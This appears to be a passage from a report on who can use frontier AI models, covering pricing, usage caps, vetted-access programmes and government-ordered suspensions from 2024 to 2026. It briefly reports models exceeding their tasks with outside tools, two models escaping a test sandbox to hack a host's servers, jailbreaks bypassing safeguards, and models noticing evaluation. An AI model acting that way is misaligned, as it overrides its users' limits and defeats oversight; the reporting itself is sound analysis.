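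The first reply is correct but understates the value of the freedom. Someone with their own copy of a model doesn't depend on the developer's prices, limits or goodwill, unlike a firm that builds its business on someone else's servers. Government rules would change who holds power over that firm without giving the firm any. The handcuffs comparison also fits surveillance software better than it fits a language model. A tenant needs no legal authority to have a model draft a complaint to the landlord, and Seger and her co-authors expect people with little education to gain from this kind of help.

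Structured access could give a billion people free use of a model or limit it to 50 approved companies. It can also allow some inspection. Shevlane suggests that outside researchers could send the developer a program that examines the model's internal workings, and the developer could run it and return the results without revealing the weights.

### GPT-4 in March 2024

GPT-4 was the best known of the early 2024 models, and whether an ordinary person could use it depended on which company's website they visited. At ChatGPT, the answer was no unless they paid. OpenAI's *Pricing* set out these plans in spring 2024:

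| ChatGPT plan | Monthly price per user | Best language model | Use of GPT-4 | Context length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | GPT-3.5 | none | 8,000 |
| Plus | $20 | GPT-4 | standard | 32,000 |
| Team | $25 if billed annually, $30 if billed monthly | GPT-4 | expanded | 32,000 |
| Enterprise | by arrangement | GPT-4 | unlimited | 128,000 |

ChatGPT's free plan allowed unlimited messages, but only to GPT-3.5, which had scored near the bottom on the bar exam. Many people who judged AI by the free version had never used GPT-4.

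Subscribers had a message cap, but the price list didn't include the number. In *Chat Limits too low! 40 message per 3hours on GPT4?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users quote the company's help page, which set the cap at 40 messages every three hours as of 5 January 2024. OpenAI could change the number with demand, and unused messages didn't carry over. Several users were angry that they had learned of the cap only after paying. One used the whole allowance trying to get a picture of two correctly spelled words, and another counted 17 questions before hitting the cap. In a second thread, *You've reached the current usage cap for GPT-4*, someone writing on OpenAI's behalf blamed a shortage of computing power and said the company disliked the caps too.

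At 40 messages every three hours, a subscriber could send at most 120 in an eight-hour working day. That is plenty for occasional questions, but not much for someone who works with the model all day and spends half the messages correcting it.

Microsoft offered GPT-4 for free through its chatbot, Copilot. On 12 March 2024, a Microsoft executive announced that the free version now used GPT-4 Turbo instead of the original GPT-4 (Tom's Guide, *Microsoft is giving Copilot users access to GPT-4-Turbo for free*, 2024). Until then, GPT-4 Turbo had required Copilot Pro, which cost $20 a month (Neowin, *Microsoft has added the GPT-4 Turbo LLM to the free version*, 2024). Free users had to choose the "Creative" or "Precise" conversation style to get the new model (Beebom, *Microsoft Copilot Makes GPT-4 Turbo Free for Everyone to Use*, 2024), so some probably missed it. Microsoft sold paying customers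 "priority access" to the same models.

Software developers could pay by the token through the API. OpenAI's *Language models* gives GPT-4's price as $30 per million tokens of input and $60 per million tokens of output, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Turbo Preview* gives $10 and $30 for the newer GPT-4 Turbo. A question of 1,000 tokens with an answer of 500 tokens cost 6 cents with GPT-4 and 2.5 cents with GPT-4 Turbo. For the price of a month's subscription, a developer could ask about 330 such questions with GPT-4 or 800 with GPT-4 Turbo. Long conversations cost more because the model doesn't retain earlier messages, so the developer's software has to resend them with each new one. The API did not have the 40-message cap, but OpenAI gave new customers a spending limit and raised it as they built up a record.

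None of this helped people in countries that OpenAI did not serve. In June 2024 the company supported 188 countries and regions, but not mainland China, Hong Kong or Macao, according to Yicai Global's *US OpenAI to Block Access to Its AI Tools in China*. *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere* also lists Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Venezuela as places without official support. China alone has more than a sixth of the world's people.

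ChatGPT was not available in mainland China, but many Chinese start-ups still used OpenAI's API to build their own products, Reuters (2024) reported. OpenAI then emailed users there that it would block this traffic from 9 July, which gave the start-ups about two weeks to find another model. Critics of structured access worry about this kind of dependence.

Insiders also had more access than the public. The public never got the early version of GPT-4 that Bubeck's team at Microsoft had described as showing sparks of AGI. OpenAI did not release GPT-4's weights, so outsiders could not run the model themselves or examine its internal workings.

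### Three standards of access

Access varies in many ways, so a yes-or-no answer is not very informative. Three standards, ordered by how much control they give the user, are enough for most comparisons.

| Standard | What it requires | Did GPT-4 meet it in March 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Anyone can try it | most adults in the countries served can use the system free, without special approval, at least a few times a day | yes, through Copilot |
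| 2. Anyone can rely on it | people in nearly every country can use the developer's best version for a full day's work, at a price most workers there can afford and within limits they know in advance | no |
| 3. Anyone can run it | anyone can download, inspect and modify the system, and run it without the developer's permission on hardware they can reasonably buy or rent | no |

GPT-4's results don't depend much on the exact wording of these standards, though someone could reasonably require more or fewer free messages. Most adults with an internet connection in a country that Microsoft served could try GPT-4 for free through Microsoft. OpenAI's own free service would have failed the first standard.

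GPT-4 failed the second standard because OpenAI could change the message cap at any time, excluded whole countries, and charged $20 a month, which is a lot in many of the countries it served. The subscription would cost someone who earns $2,000 a year 12% of their income. A professional in a rich country came much closer to being able to rely on GPT-4, and the cap was the main obstacle.

Structured access can meet the first two standards but not the third, because it is designed to keep the weights from users. A system that meets the third standard doesn't always meet the second. A person with an old laptop and no technical training may get more from a good hosted service than from model weights they can't run. In early 2024, people could download Llama 2 or Mixtral 8x7B, but these were weaker than GPT-4.

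A higher standard of access isn't always better. If a model can help someone break into a hospital's computers, there is a strong case against letting anyone run it unsupervised, and in 2026 developers have withheld some abilities of their strongest models even from people who only want to try them. The three standards measure who can use a system and how freely, but not who profits from it or who sets the rules. A system could meet all three while its developer kept all the money and ignored the public's wishes.

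How accessible AGI was in early 2024 also depends on what counts as AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig included LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, among the models they called AGI. By their definition, people with suitable hardware could already run an AGI at home, and the third standard was met or nearly met. If GPT-4 was the first AGI, people could try it but not rely on it or run it themselves. By the definition in OpenAI's charter, no AGI existed yet for anyone to use.

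## Who is allowed to use the strongest models?

Anthropic released two versions of its strongest model, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anyone can buy Fable, but according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only organisations that the company has vetted can buy Mythos.

For several years after ChatGPT came out, launching a model normally meant opening it to everyone, as the Spanish technology site Xataka (2026) points out. But in 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each withheld a model, or some of its abilities, from the public. The US government also influenced who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of these restrictions are forms of structured access, but they differ in who gets in, how long everyone else waits, and who decides.

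### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners besides Anthropic, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The model was expensive, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits.

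Anthropic held Mythos Preview back because it was so good at finding flaws in software. The company said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser (quoted in Willison, 2026). Many were "zero-day" flaws, which the software's makers don't yet know about and so haven't fixed. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair them before attackers had a similar model. It attributes the skill to the model's general ability to understand and change complex software. If that is right, developers can't easily make a model much better at programming without also making it better at hacking.

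By 2 June, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need tools this good. With about 200 members, the programme covered at most about one in a thousand of them.

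Sam Altman of OpenAI dismissed the approach as "fear-based marketing", according to The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site that cites TechCrunch. Days later, on 7 May, OpenAI began giving a small group of vetted teams GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 that was more willing to help with security work. But the public could already use the ordinary GPT-5.5, whereas Anthropic had withheld all of Mythos Preview from the public, even for work unrelated to security.

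### One model in two versions

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Glasswing members got Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted.

The difference is what Anthropic calls classifiers, separate AI systems that check for signs of misuse. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a competing model on a stronger model's answers. When a classifier detects a request in one of these areas, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable. South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) quotes a company manager's example of a student who asks for help finding vulnerabilities in software. Fable won't help with this, so the student gets Opus 4.8's response.

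Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. But Fable passed most requests about biology and chemistry to the older model, including harmless ones, so the average doesn't reflect a biologist's experience. Anthropic admitted that it had made the safeguards too broad so it could release the model sooner. It planned a separate programme to let approved biology researchers use Fable with the biology and chemistry safeguards off but the cyber safeguards on.

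Anthropic also promised to tell users whenever the older model answered. But two days after the launch, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that the company was changing course after criticism that it had quietly downgraded some requests. A user who doesn't know about a downgrade may wrongly conclude that the new model is bad at the task, or trust an answer that the new model would have corrected.

The same division still applied to the 5.2 versions in November. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports the company's figure that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Security teams and life scientists can now apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, rather than waiting for an invitation to Glasswing. Anthropic sells Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 to the public with safeguards, and security teams can also apply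 to use those models' advanced cyber abilities. On most of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 is only about as good at finding vulnerabilities as Opus 5.5. So the vetting now controls who may use certain abilities, many of which are also in models that anyone can buy.

For most other work, such as architecture, the public Fable 5.2 is nearly as capable as the Mythos 5.2 that vetted security companies can use, though it may be more limited for virologists. On a test of scientific work at a computer, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. It also reports that Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, compared with the 15.8% that the Center for AI Safety had published for Fable 5.

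### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became public, the US Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods abroad, to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

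Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model*, reports that the order came after researchers at Amazon found prompts that got past Fable's safeguards and made it give information about cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with senior officials the day before the order. Officials then held calls with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

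The two sides gave different accounts of what happened next. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused. A person familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had only 90 minutes to pull the model and no earlier warning of a threat to national security. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the supposed bypass essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix any flaws. The company said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, such as GPT-5.5, could also find.

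Anthropic argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to such "jailbreaks", so recalling every model with a narrow one would stop nearly all new releases. This is a strong objection to using the same rule for every model, but the government did not regard the models as equally dangerous. An official told Axios that other models on the market posed less risk because they were less capable than Mythos. A narrow jailbreak matters more in a more capable model. Anthropic's better point is that this jailbreak had exposed nothing special. If its description of the Amazon report is accurate, withdrawing the model from everyone was disproportionate.

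The administration also had a separate quarrel with Anthropic over the limits the company wanted on military use of its models. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, said he could not tell whether officials were punishing Anthropic or were extremely hawkish about security. Sacks denied any connection with the earlier dispute.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026). The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) puts their number at more than 100. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 began to return the next day after a 19-day absence.

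From 26 June, in the last few days of the suspension, selected American organisations could use a version with fewer safeguards, while the public, including Americans, could not use the safer version.

### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary process

On 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. At the request of the same administration, it released the model only to what it called a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI said it had told the government who the partners were. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government approved customers one by one. It called this the first time an American company had launched a frontier model with a government-managed access list.

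Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI complied with the request but did not want it to become the "long-term default". GPT-5.6 became available to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a White House official denied that the government had given OpenAI permission, on the grounds that none was needed. An executive order President Trump had signed on 2 June set up a voluntary review of new models and ruled out compulsory licences. In principle, a company could therefore ignore a request to delay a release.

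In practice, refusing the government's request would have been risky in June. The government had just used export controls, rather than a licensing rule, to force a competitor to withdraw its best model within hours. Another official had said that any future model as capable as Mythos would need to go through the government before release. OpenAI may have been happy to cooperate, but these events made the request hard to treat as optional.

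### OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra and its successors

By September, OpenAI was restricting abilities on its own initiative. When it released GPT-6 Astra that month, it rated the model's cyber abilities "Critical", the highest risk level in its safety framework, and allowed only a small group of testers to use them fully. Paying customers got the rest of the model. This resembles the division between Fable and Mythos, except that OpenAI did not first limit the whole model to selected organisations for two months.

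OpenAI then cancelled the release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Xataka, the company had the model ready for its annual developers' conference and withdrew it the day before. The model had failed tests of whether it stayed within its instructions. It did work outside its assigned task without the user's permission, and used outside tools and services to do so. Vetting customers would not have solved this, because the danger came from the model's own behaviour rather than from a malicious user. OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra as a research project.

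In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as the company's new frontier model. It is available to developers and to customers on several paid ChatGPT plans. OpenAI again rates the model's cyber abilities as Critical. CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades* reports that safeguards restrict certain high-risk requests and that OpenAI plans to support approved defensive research through a programme called Daybreak. The model is also OpenAI's first public model rated "High" for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

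### Gemini 4 Argon

Google released Gemini 4 Argon in stages. On 30 September it gave the model to vetted cybersecurity experts in its Fairwind programme, saying it wanted to avoid misuse by hackers. It also voluntarily gave the US government early access, according to an AFP report in The Standard. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* explains that Fairwind members can't share or resell their access, and that each organisation has to limit it to approved teams.

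Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports that two weeks later Google opened the model to developers, businesses and two of its paid consumer plans, but not to free users. Since then, the main barrier to ordinary use of Argon has been price rather than permission. Permission still matters for security work, because Fairwind gives defenders a version with special cyber abilities. Google planned to admit hundreds more members to Fairwind, according to The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*.

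### How long the public waited

| Model or ability | Restricted from | Who could use it at first | Stated reason | When the public got a version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | about 50 organisations, later about 200 | time for defenders to fix flaws | after 9 weeks, as Fable 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 and later versions | 9 June | Glasswing members, later vetted applicants | misuse in cyberattacks and biology | same day with safeguards; not without them |
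| Claude Fable 5 | 12 June | nobody | government's fear of a jailbreak | restored after 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | partners known to the US government | government's request | after 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities | September | a small group of testers | Critical cyber risk | not released by December |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | end of September | no customers | it went beyond its authorised tasks | never; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November |
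| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | vetted cybersecurity experts, US government | misuse by hackers | after 2 weeks, for paying users |

Amodei has reportedly said that Anthropic delayed wider access to Mythos by four months. That figure doesn't match the published dates. The public first got a model of this class two months after the April announcement, and had uninterrupted access from early July, at about twelve weeks. If wider access means Mythos without its safeguards, most people still didn't have it in December, after eight months. Four months could be right only if he was counting from an earlier date, such as when Anthropic's own staff began using the model.

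Except for abilities that developers still withhold, the waits in the table ranged from 13 days to nine weeks, which is short compared with the several months that often passed between major models. But each wait starts when the company announced the model, so it leaves out the time the company used the model in private. The full access lag, the time between a capability first existing and a given group being able to use it, includes that private period.

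### Use inside the companies

Companies rarely say how long that is, but they describe what their staff do with unreleased models. On the day Google announced Argon, thousands of its employees were already using it, according to InfoCom's *Η Google παρουσιάζει το νέο μοντέλο αιχμής, το Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). They used it to translate old code into a safer programming language and to look for wasted memory in data centres. Google expected to save more than 300 tebibytes of memory, roughly the amount in 20,000 ordinary laptops.

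Some outsiders also get access to models before release. Denar's *Anthropic шокираше* reports that selected partners had been using Fable 5.2 for some time before it was released, and that the model had already solved two open problems in theoretical physics. On the day of the release, a start-up called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of a well-known conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. It had used an unreleased Anthropic model that others working on the conjecture could not buy, and Anthropic would not say whether this was Fable 5.2.

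The larger advantage may go to the developers. The same article describes an estimate by METR, the evaluation organisation, that Anthropic's internal models had roughly doubled the speed of the company's AI progress, though METR considered the figure very uncertain. If it is close to right, a company that keeps a model to itself for three months could make about as much progress in that time as it used to make in six. A competitor with only public models would fall further behind.

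Keeping a model inside a company doesn't make it safe, either. In July, two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke out of a sealed test environment and hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### The case for restriction

The best argument for restriction is that attackers can use a new ability faster than defenders can respond. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, Mythos needed 31 minutes to write a working attack on a publicly known Windows vulnerability. When a company releases a fix, attackers can often work out what it fixed and attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Many organisations take days or weeks to install updates, so most of them will be exposed if an attack takes half an hour to write.

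Giving the model first to the people who maintain the software lets them repair some of the flaws before that race begins. Vetting also doesn't depend on the model recognising a bad request. Mediasat reports that in August hackers got past the safeguards of the coding agent Cursor by describing a break-in as a simulation, then used it to attack seven companies. A customer can lie to a vetting team too, but that is harder than lying in a prompt, and the developer knows whose account to close.

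A head start is only useful if people repair the flaws they find, since an unrepaired flaw leaves users as exposed as before. Anthropic admits that the slow part is now verifying, disclosing and repairing flaws rather than finding them. The 10,000 flaws that partners had found by June are good evidence that the ability was real, but weaker evidence that the delay had made people safer.

The head start is also temporary. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, and thought that some might release them without safeguards. Restricting access can still help, because a delay of a few months can prevent attacks on software that developers repair in that time. If repairs are slow, that is a reason to speed them up rather than to drop the restriction.

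In biology, Anthropic asked its models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell in viruses that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. The models did better than specialised programs without being trained for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. But Anthropic notes that shell assembly is the simplest trait of this kind to predict, so the test is far from showing that Mythos could help make a weapon.

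If a model could do that, though, a short delay would help much less than it does with software. A company can send a browser fix to a billion computers in a few days, but nobody can do the same for the human immune system. A developer that takes the biological danger seriously may have to keep those safeguards for years, which will hold back legitimate researchers unless the vetting programmes grow quickly. By November, anyone in the life sciences could at least apply.

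### The case against restriction

One complaint is that restricting access favours organisations that are already powerful. Most of Glasswing's launch partners were large American companies. When the US government allowed Mythos 5 to return in June, MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) said the clearance was for US organisations. A few weeks earlier, however, Anthropic had invited partners in more than 15 countries to use Mythos Preview.

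Defenders of the programme can reply that it protects people who never use the model. When Linux maintainers repair a flaw, the repair also reaches a clinic in Kenya that runs Linux. This is true of shared software, but the clinic may also depend on a local supplier's booking system that nobody in the programme has examined, so that supplier needs its own access to the model.

The June suspension made the international part of the complaint much stronger. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK were using Fable 5 when it disappeared. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. OpenAI had cut off Chinese start-ups in 2024, but this time the US government had cut off its allies as well. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude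 Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need controls to check their AI users' nationality. Such controls would let a government exclude foreigners without interrupting service to its own citizens, which would make another order easier to issue.

Restriction also makes a developer's claims harder to check. Xataka points out that Google published Argon's results itself, when very few outsiders could use the model. Some outsiders do test models before release. Anthropic paid people to look for a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities in Fable 5, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. Anthropic also disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made some progress towards one in a short test. These checks are useful, but the company chose most of the testers, and the bypass that led to the suspension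 came to light only after the public release.

Tests before release also have limits that more testers would not remove. Anthropic says that outputs from the 5.2 models mention suspicion of being evaluated more often than those from its other recent models, which makes it harder to predict how the 5.2 models will behave in real use. This is a reason to let more people use a model and report problems, but equally a reason to start with a few users, so that a model that behaves badly does less harm. Releasing a model in stages, as Google did with Argon, takes both into account.

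Developers also have commercial motives for restricting their models. Fable's safeguard against distillation protects Anthropic's business, because a competitor that trained on Fable's answers could build a similar model cheaply. Xataka reports that OpenAI had just stopped a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and that OpenAI blamed it partly on people linked to the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic argues that a copied model might reach the public without safeguards. That worry is reasonable, but a developer could use it to justify blocking almost any competitor from learning from its model.

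The cyber and biology safeguards are harder to explain as a way of making money, because they send paying customers to a weaker model and many users complained about them. Altman's accusation of marketing fits the April announcement better, since it won Anthropic a lot of attention for a product hardly anyone could buy. But a restriction that benefited Anthropic could still have been justified, and Altman's own company restricted a model for the same reason within days and later restricted much stronger ones.

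At present the companies mostly decide who can use the strongest models, using criteria that outsiders can't audit. Anthropic says that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law, provided it is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. By Anthropic's account, the June order met none of these conditions, since the letter did not explain the danger. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that such orders could make AI companies less open with the government about what their models can do. The voluntary process depends on that openness, because officials can't review an ability that a company hasn't told them about.

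## What does paying more buy?

For most people, who will never apply for a vetted version of a model, access depends mainly on what they pay each month. In March 2024, someone paying $20 a month for ChatGPT used the same GPT-4 as a company on OpenAI's most expensive plan, but with tighter limits. By late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sold individual plans for $100 a month or more. These plans offer much more use of the companies' strongest models, and Google's $20 plan doesn't include its strongest model.

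### Free, $20 and $100 plans

The table shows what the three companies offered individuals in the United States between October and early December 2026. OpenAI's limits are for GPT-6 Astra, which GPT-6.2 Astra has since succeeded.

| | Free | About $20 a month | $100 a month or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: models | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra for office and coding tasks, but not in ordinary chat | GPT-6 Astra in ordinary chat too |
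| OpenAI: amount of use | unlimited text chats | roughly 5 to 45 Astra messages every five hours | no five-hour limit, but still an overall allowance |
| Anthropic: models | Claude Sonnet and Haiku | Opus as well; Fable for an extra charge | Fable as well |
| Anthropic: amount of use | limited | standard allowance | 5 or 10 times the standard weekly allowance |
| Google: models | chosen automatically, sometimes Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Gemini 4 Neon | Gemini 4 Carbon |
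| Google: amount of use | basic allowance | 4 times the basic allowance | 20 or 80 times the basic allowance |

ChatGPT Plus costs $20, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go*, and OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists Pro plans at $100, $200 and $500. Google's *Get more out of Gemini* lists Google AI Pro at $19.99 and Ultra at $99.99 or $199.99. In mid-2026, Anthropic's Pro plan cost $17 to $20 and its Max plan cost at least $100, according to FreeAcademy's *Claude Pro vs Max vs Free (2026)*. Anthropic has since added a top plan, also called Ultra.

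Claude's free plan includes Anthropic's smaller models, Sonnet and Haiku, but not Opus or Fable. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* explains that Pro subscribers can use Fable, the company's strongest public model, only by buying credits. Max and Ultra subscribers can spend up to half their weekly allowance on Fable, which uses up the allowance faster than other models. Until 19 July, Pro subscribers had Fable at no extra charge. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* reports that Anthropic had found demand for Fable hard to manage. Anthropic gave Pro subscribers a one-time $100 credit, after which they had to pay API prices.

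OpenAI is more generous with ordinary conversation. In August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* promised free users unlimited text chats with GPT-5.6 Luna and a "Think" button for harder questions. Luna is the smallest model in its family, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026). The Go plan, at $8 a month, provides more images, files and data analysis, but OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?* shows that its subscribers still use Luna.

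A $20 ChatGPT subscription includes Astra in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in ChatGPT Work, its product for longer office tasks. OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* estimates that a subscriber can send Astra 5 to 45 messages every five hours, compared with 350 to 3,000 for the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna. The ranges are wide because one message may be a request for a single paragraph and another for a whole program.

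Google states its limits as multiples of the free allowance, so the plans' prices can be compared directly. The $20 and $100 plans both cost about $5 for as much use as the free plan allows. The $200 plan costs $2.50 for the same amount, so people who can afford it get about twice as much use for their money.

Paying can also let a user work with longer documents. In April 2026, Google allowed a context length of 32,000 tokens on the free plan, 128,000 on its $5 plan and 1 million on the more expensive ones. It warned that a model might not take into account all of a text that exceeded its limit. Free ChatGPT accounts had 27,000 tokens in June. According to OpenAI, that left room for only about 12 pages from the user, because the rest held instructions, memories and the model's own reasoning. Both companies have replaced their free models since then, so these limits may have changed. Anthropic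 lists up to 1 million tokens on every plan, including the free one, depending on the model.

Companies differ in which tools they charge for. Google's free plan includes Deep Research, which reads many web pages and writes a report. Anthropic offers its equivalent only to subscribers, and it also charges for Claude Code, its programming agent. OpenAI lets free users try Codex with a mid-range model, GPT-5.6 Terra. In September, OpenAI (2026) limited spoken conversation to three hours a day on the $20 plan and 15 hours a day on the $100 plan, with no limit on the $200 plan. Free accounts are good for asking questions, but anyone who wants a strong model to work through long tasks will usually have to pay.

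Subscribers can't be sure these terms will last. At the end of September, OpenAI reduced the allowance for new customers on its $200 plan without reducing the price, and existing customers lost the old allowance a month later. OpenAI said this was because its models had become more efficient.

### Google's change in October

Until October 2026, Google let free users try all its main Gemini models and let subscribers use them more. In April, for example, free users had limited access to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and subscribers could send it between 30 and 500 prompts a day, depending on their plan.

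On 9 October, Google also began to restrict models by plan. *Changes to Gemini model access and limits* shows that people without a plan lost Flash and Pro and kept only Flash-Lite. People on the $5 plan kept Flash but were due to lose Pro. Engadget's *Google removes free access to Gemini Flash and Pro on October 9* describes Flash-Lite as Google's most cost-effective model and suggests that people who use Gemini for coding or studying large documents may need the $20 plan.

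Free users, who had only Flash-Lite in October, got some of this back within about six weeks. According to Business Today's *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen with faster AI execution*, the free app now uses the new Hydrogen model when Google's software selects it as suitable. Hydrogen is much better than the Flash models it follows. It scored 57% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, which tests whether a model can do jobs on a computer by typing commands, compared with 18.2% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But free users can't select Hydrogen themselves, so they can't count on getting it for a particular question.

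### Why better answers cost more

Users can often get better work from AI by choosing a larger model, letting it reason for longer or running several copies of it. All of these use more computing power per request, so providers charge for them or ration them.

A model that reasons for longer writes more tokens before it answers, and the user pays for all of them. The News International's *Google brings its most powerful AI model to paying subscribers* reports that Gemini 4 Carbon uses more tokens than the earlier Argon model to explore a problem and check its output. The extra reasoning suits work such as tracing a fault through several parts of an app, but it can make the same task more expensive.

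Running several copies helps when someone can recognise a correct answer. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of programming problem with probability p, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one attempt succeeds 30% of the time, four independent attempts have a 76% chance of at least one success, and ten have a 97% chance. Greenblatt's harness for the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles worked this way, with thousands of attempts per puzzle. Real gains are usually smaller, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Picking the best of ten legal strategies is also much harder than finding the one program that passes its tests.

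Copies can also split a job. Google is previewing a feature called /swarm, in which Carbon plans a project and faster models work on parts of it at the same time. The developers warn that such systems use up a subscriber's allowance much faster than ordinary chat does.

Spending more on reasoning doesn't always help. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra did almost as well at its low reasoning setting as at its maximum once the harness (the software running the model) preserved its reasoning between moves.

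The price per token is also a poor guide to the cost of a task. When Google launched Gemini 4 Neon in November, it charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, while Carbon was at a promotional price of $2 and $10. Google nevertheless claimed that Neon cost 32% less per task because it needed fewer tokens. Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* reports that Artificial Analysis put the saving at about 17%. Business Today's *Google Gemini 4 Carbon now available* reported that Carbon's price was due to double to $4 and $20 on 1 December, which would make Neon cheaper per token as well.

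### One task at four prices

Suppose a company wants AI to check leases for unusual clauses. Each lease is 20,000 tokens (about 15,000 words), and the model replies with 5,000 tokens. In October, OpenAI charged some of its large customers $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, and $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. The table uses these prices and made-up token counts, and its last column assumes 20 leases a day for 21 working days.

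| Method | Tokens written per lease | Cost per lease | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 5,000 | $0.0045 | $1.89 |
| Astra | 5,000 | $0.45 | $189 |
| Astra, reasoning for longer | 20,000 | $1.20 | $504 |
| Four copies of Astra, each reasoning for longer | 80,000 | $4.80 | $2,016 |

The most expensive method costs more than 1,000 times as much as the cheapest, but it could still be worth the money. If missing a clause in a lease would cost the company $10,000, and the expensive method makes this one percentage point less likely, it saves $100 per lease on average. It would be a waste of money for summarising a newsletter.

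A tenant with one lease to check could probably afford $4.80 too. Price differences matter most to people who would use a strong model all day. A Claude Pro subscriber who paid API prices for Fable 5.2 would spend 36 cents on each lease. At 20 leases a day, that would add about $150 a month to a $20 subscription.

### Who pays and who uses AI

Figures on who pays for AI are much harder to find than prices. In one of the larger surveys, the AI education company Dreambase questioned 17,381 middle and high school pupils in South Korea. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that 86.1% had used generative AI. In Seoul, 16.8% paid for a service, compared with 10.3% outside the greater Seoul area.

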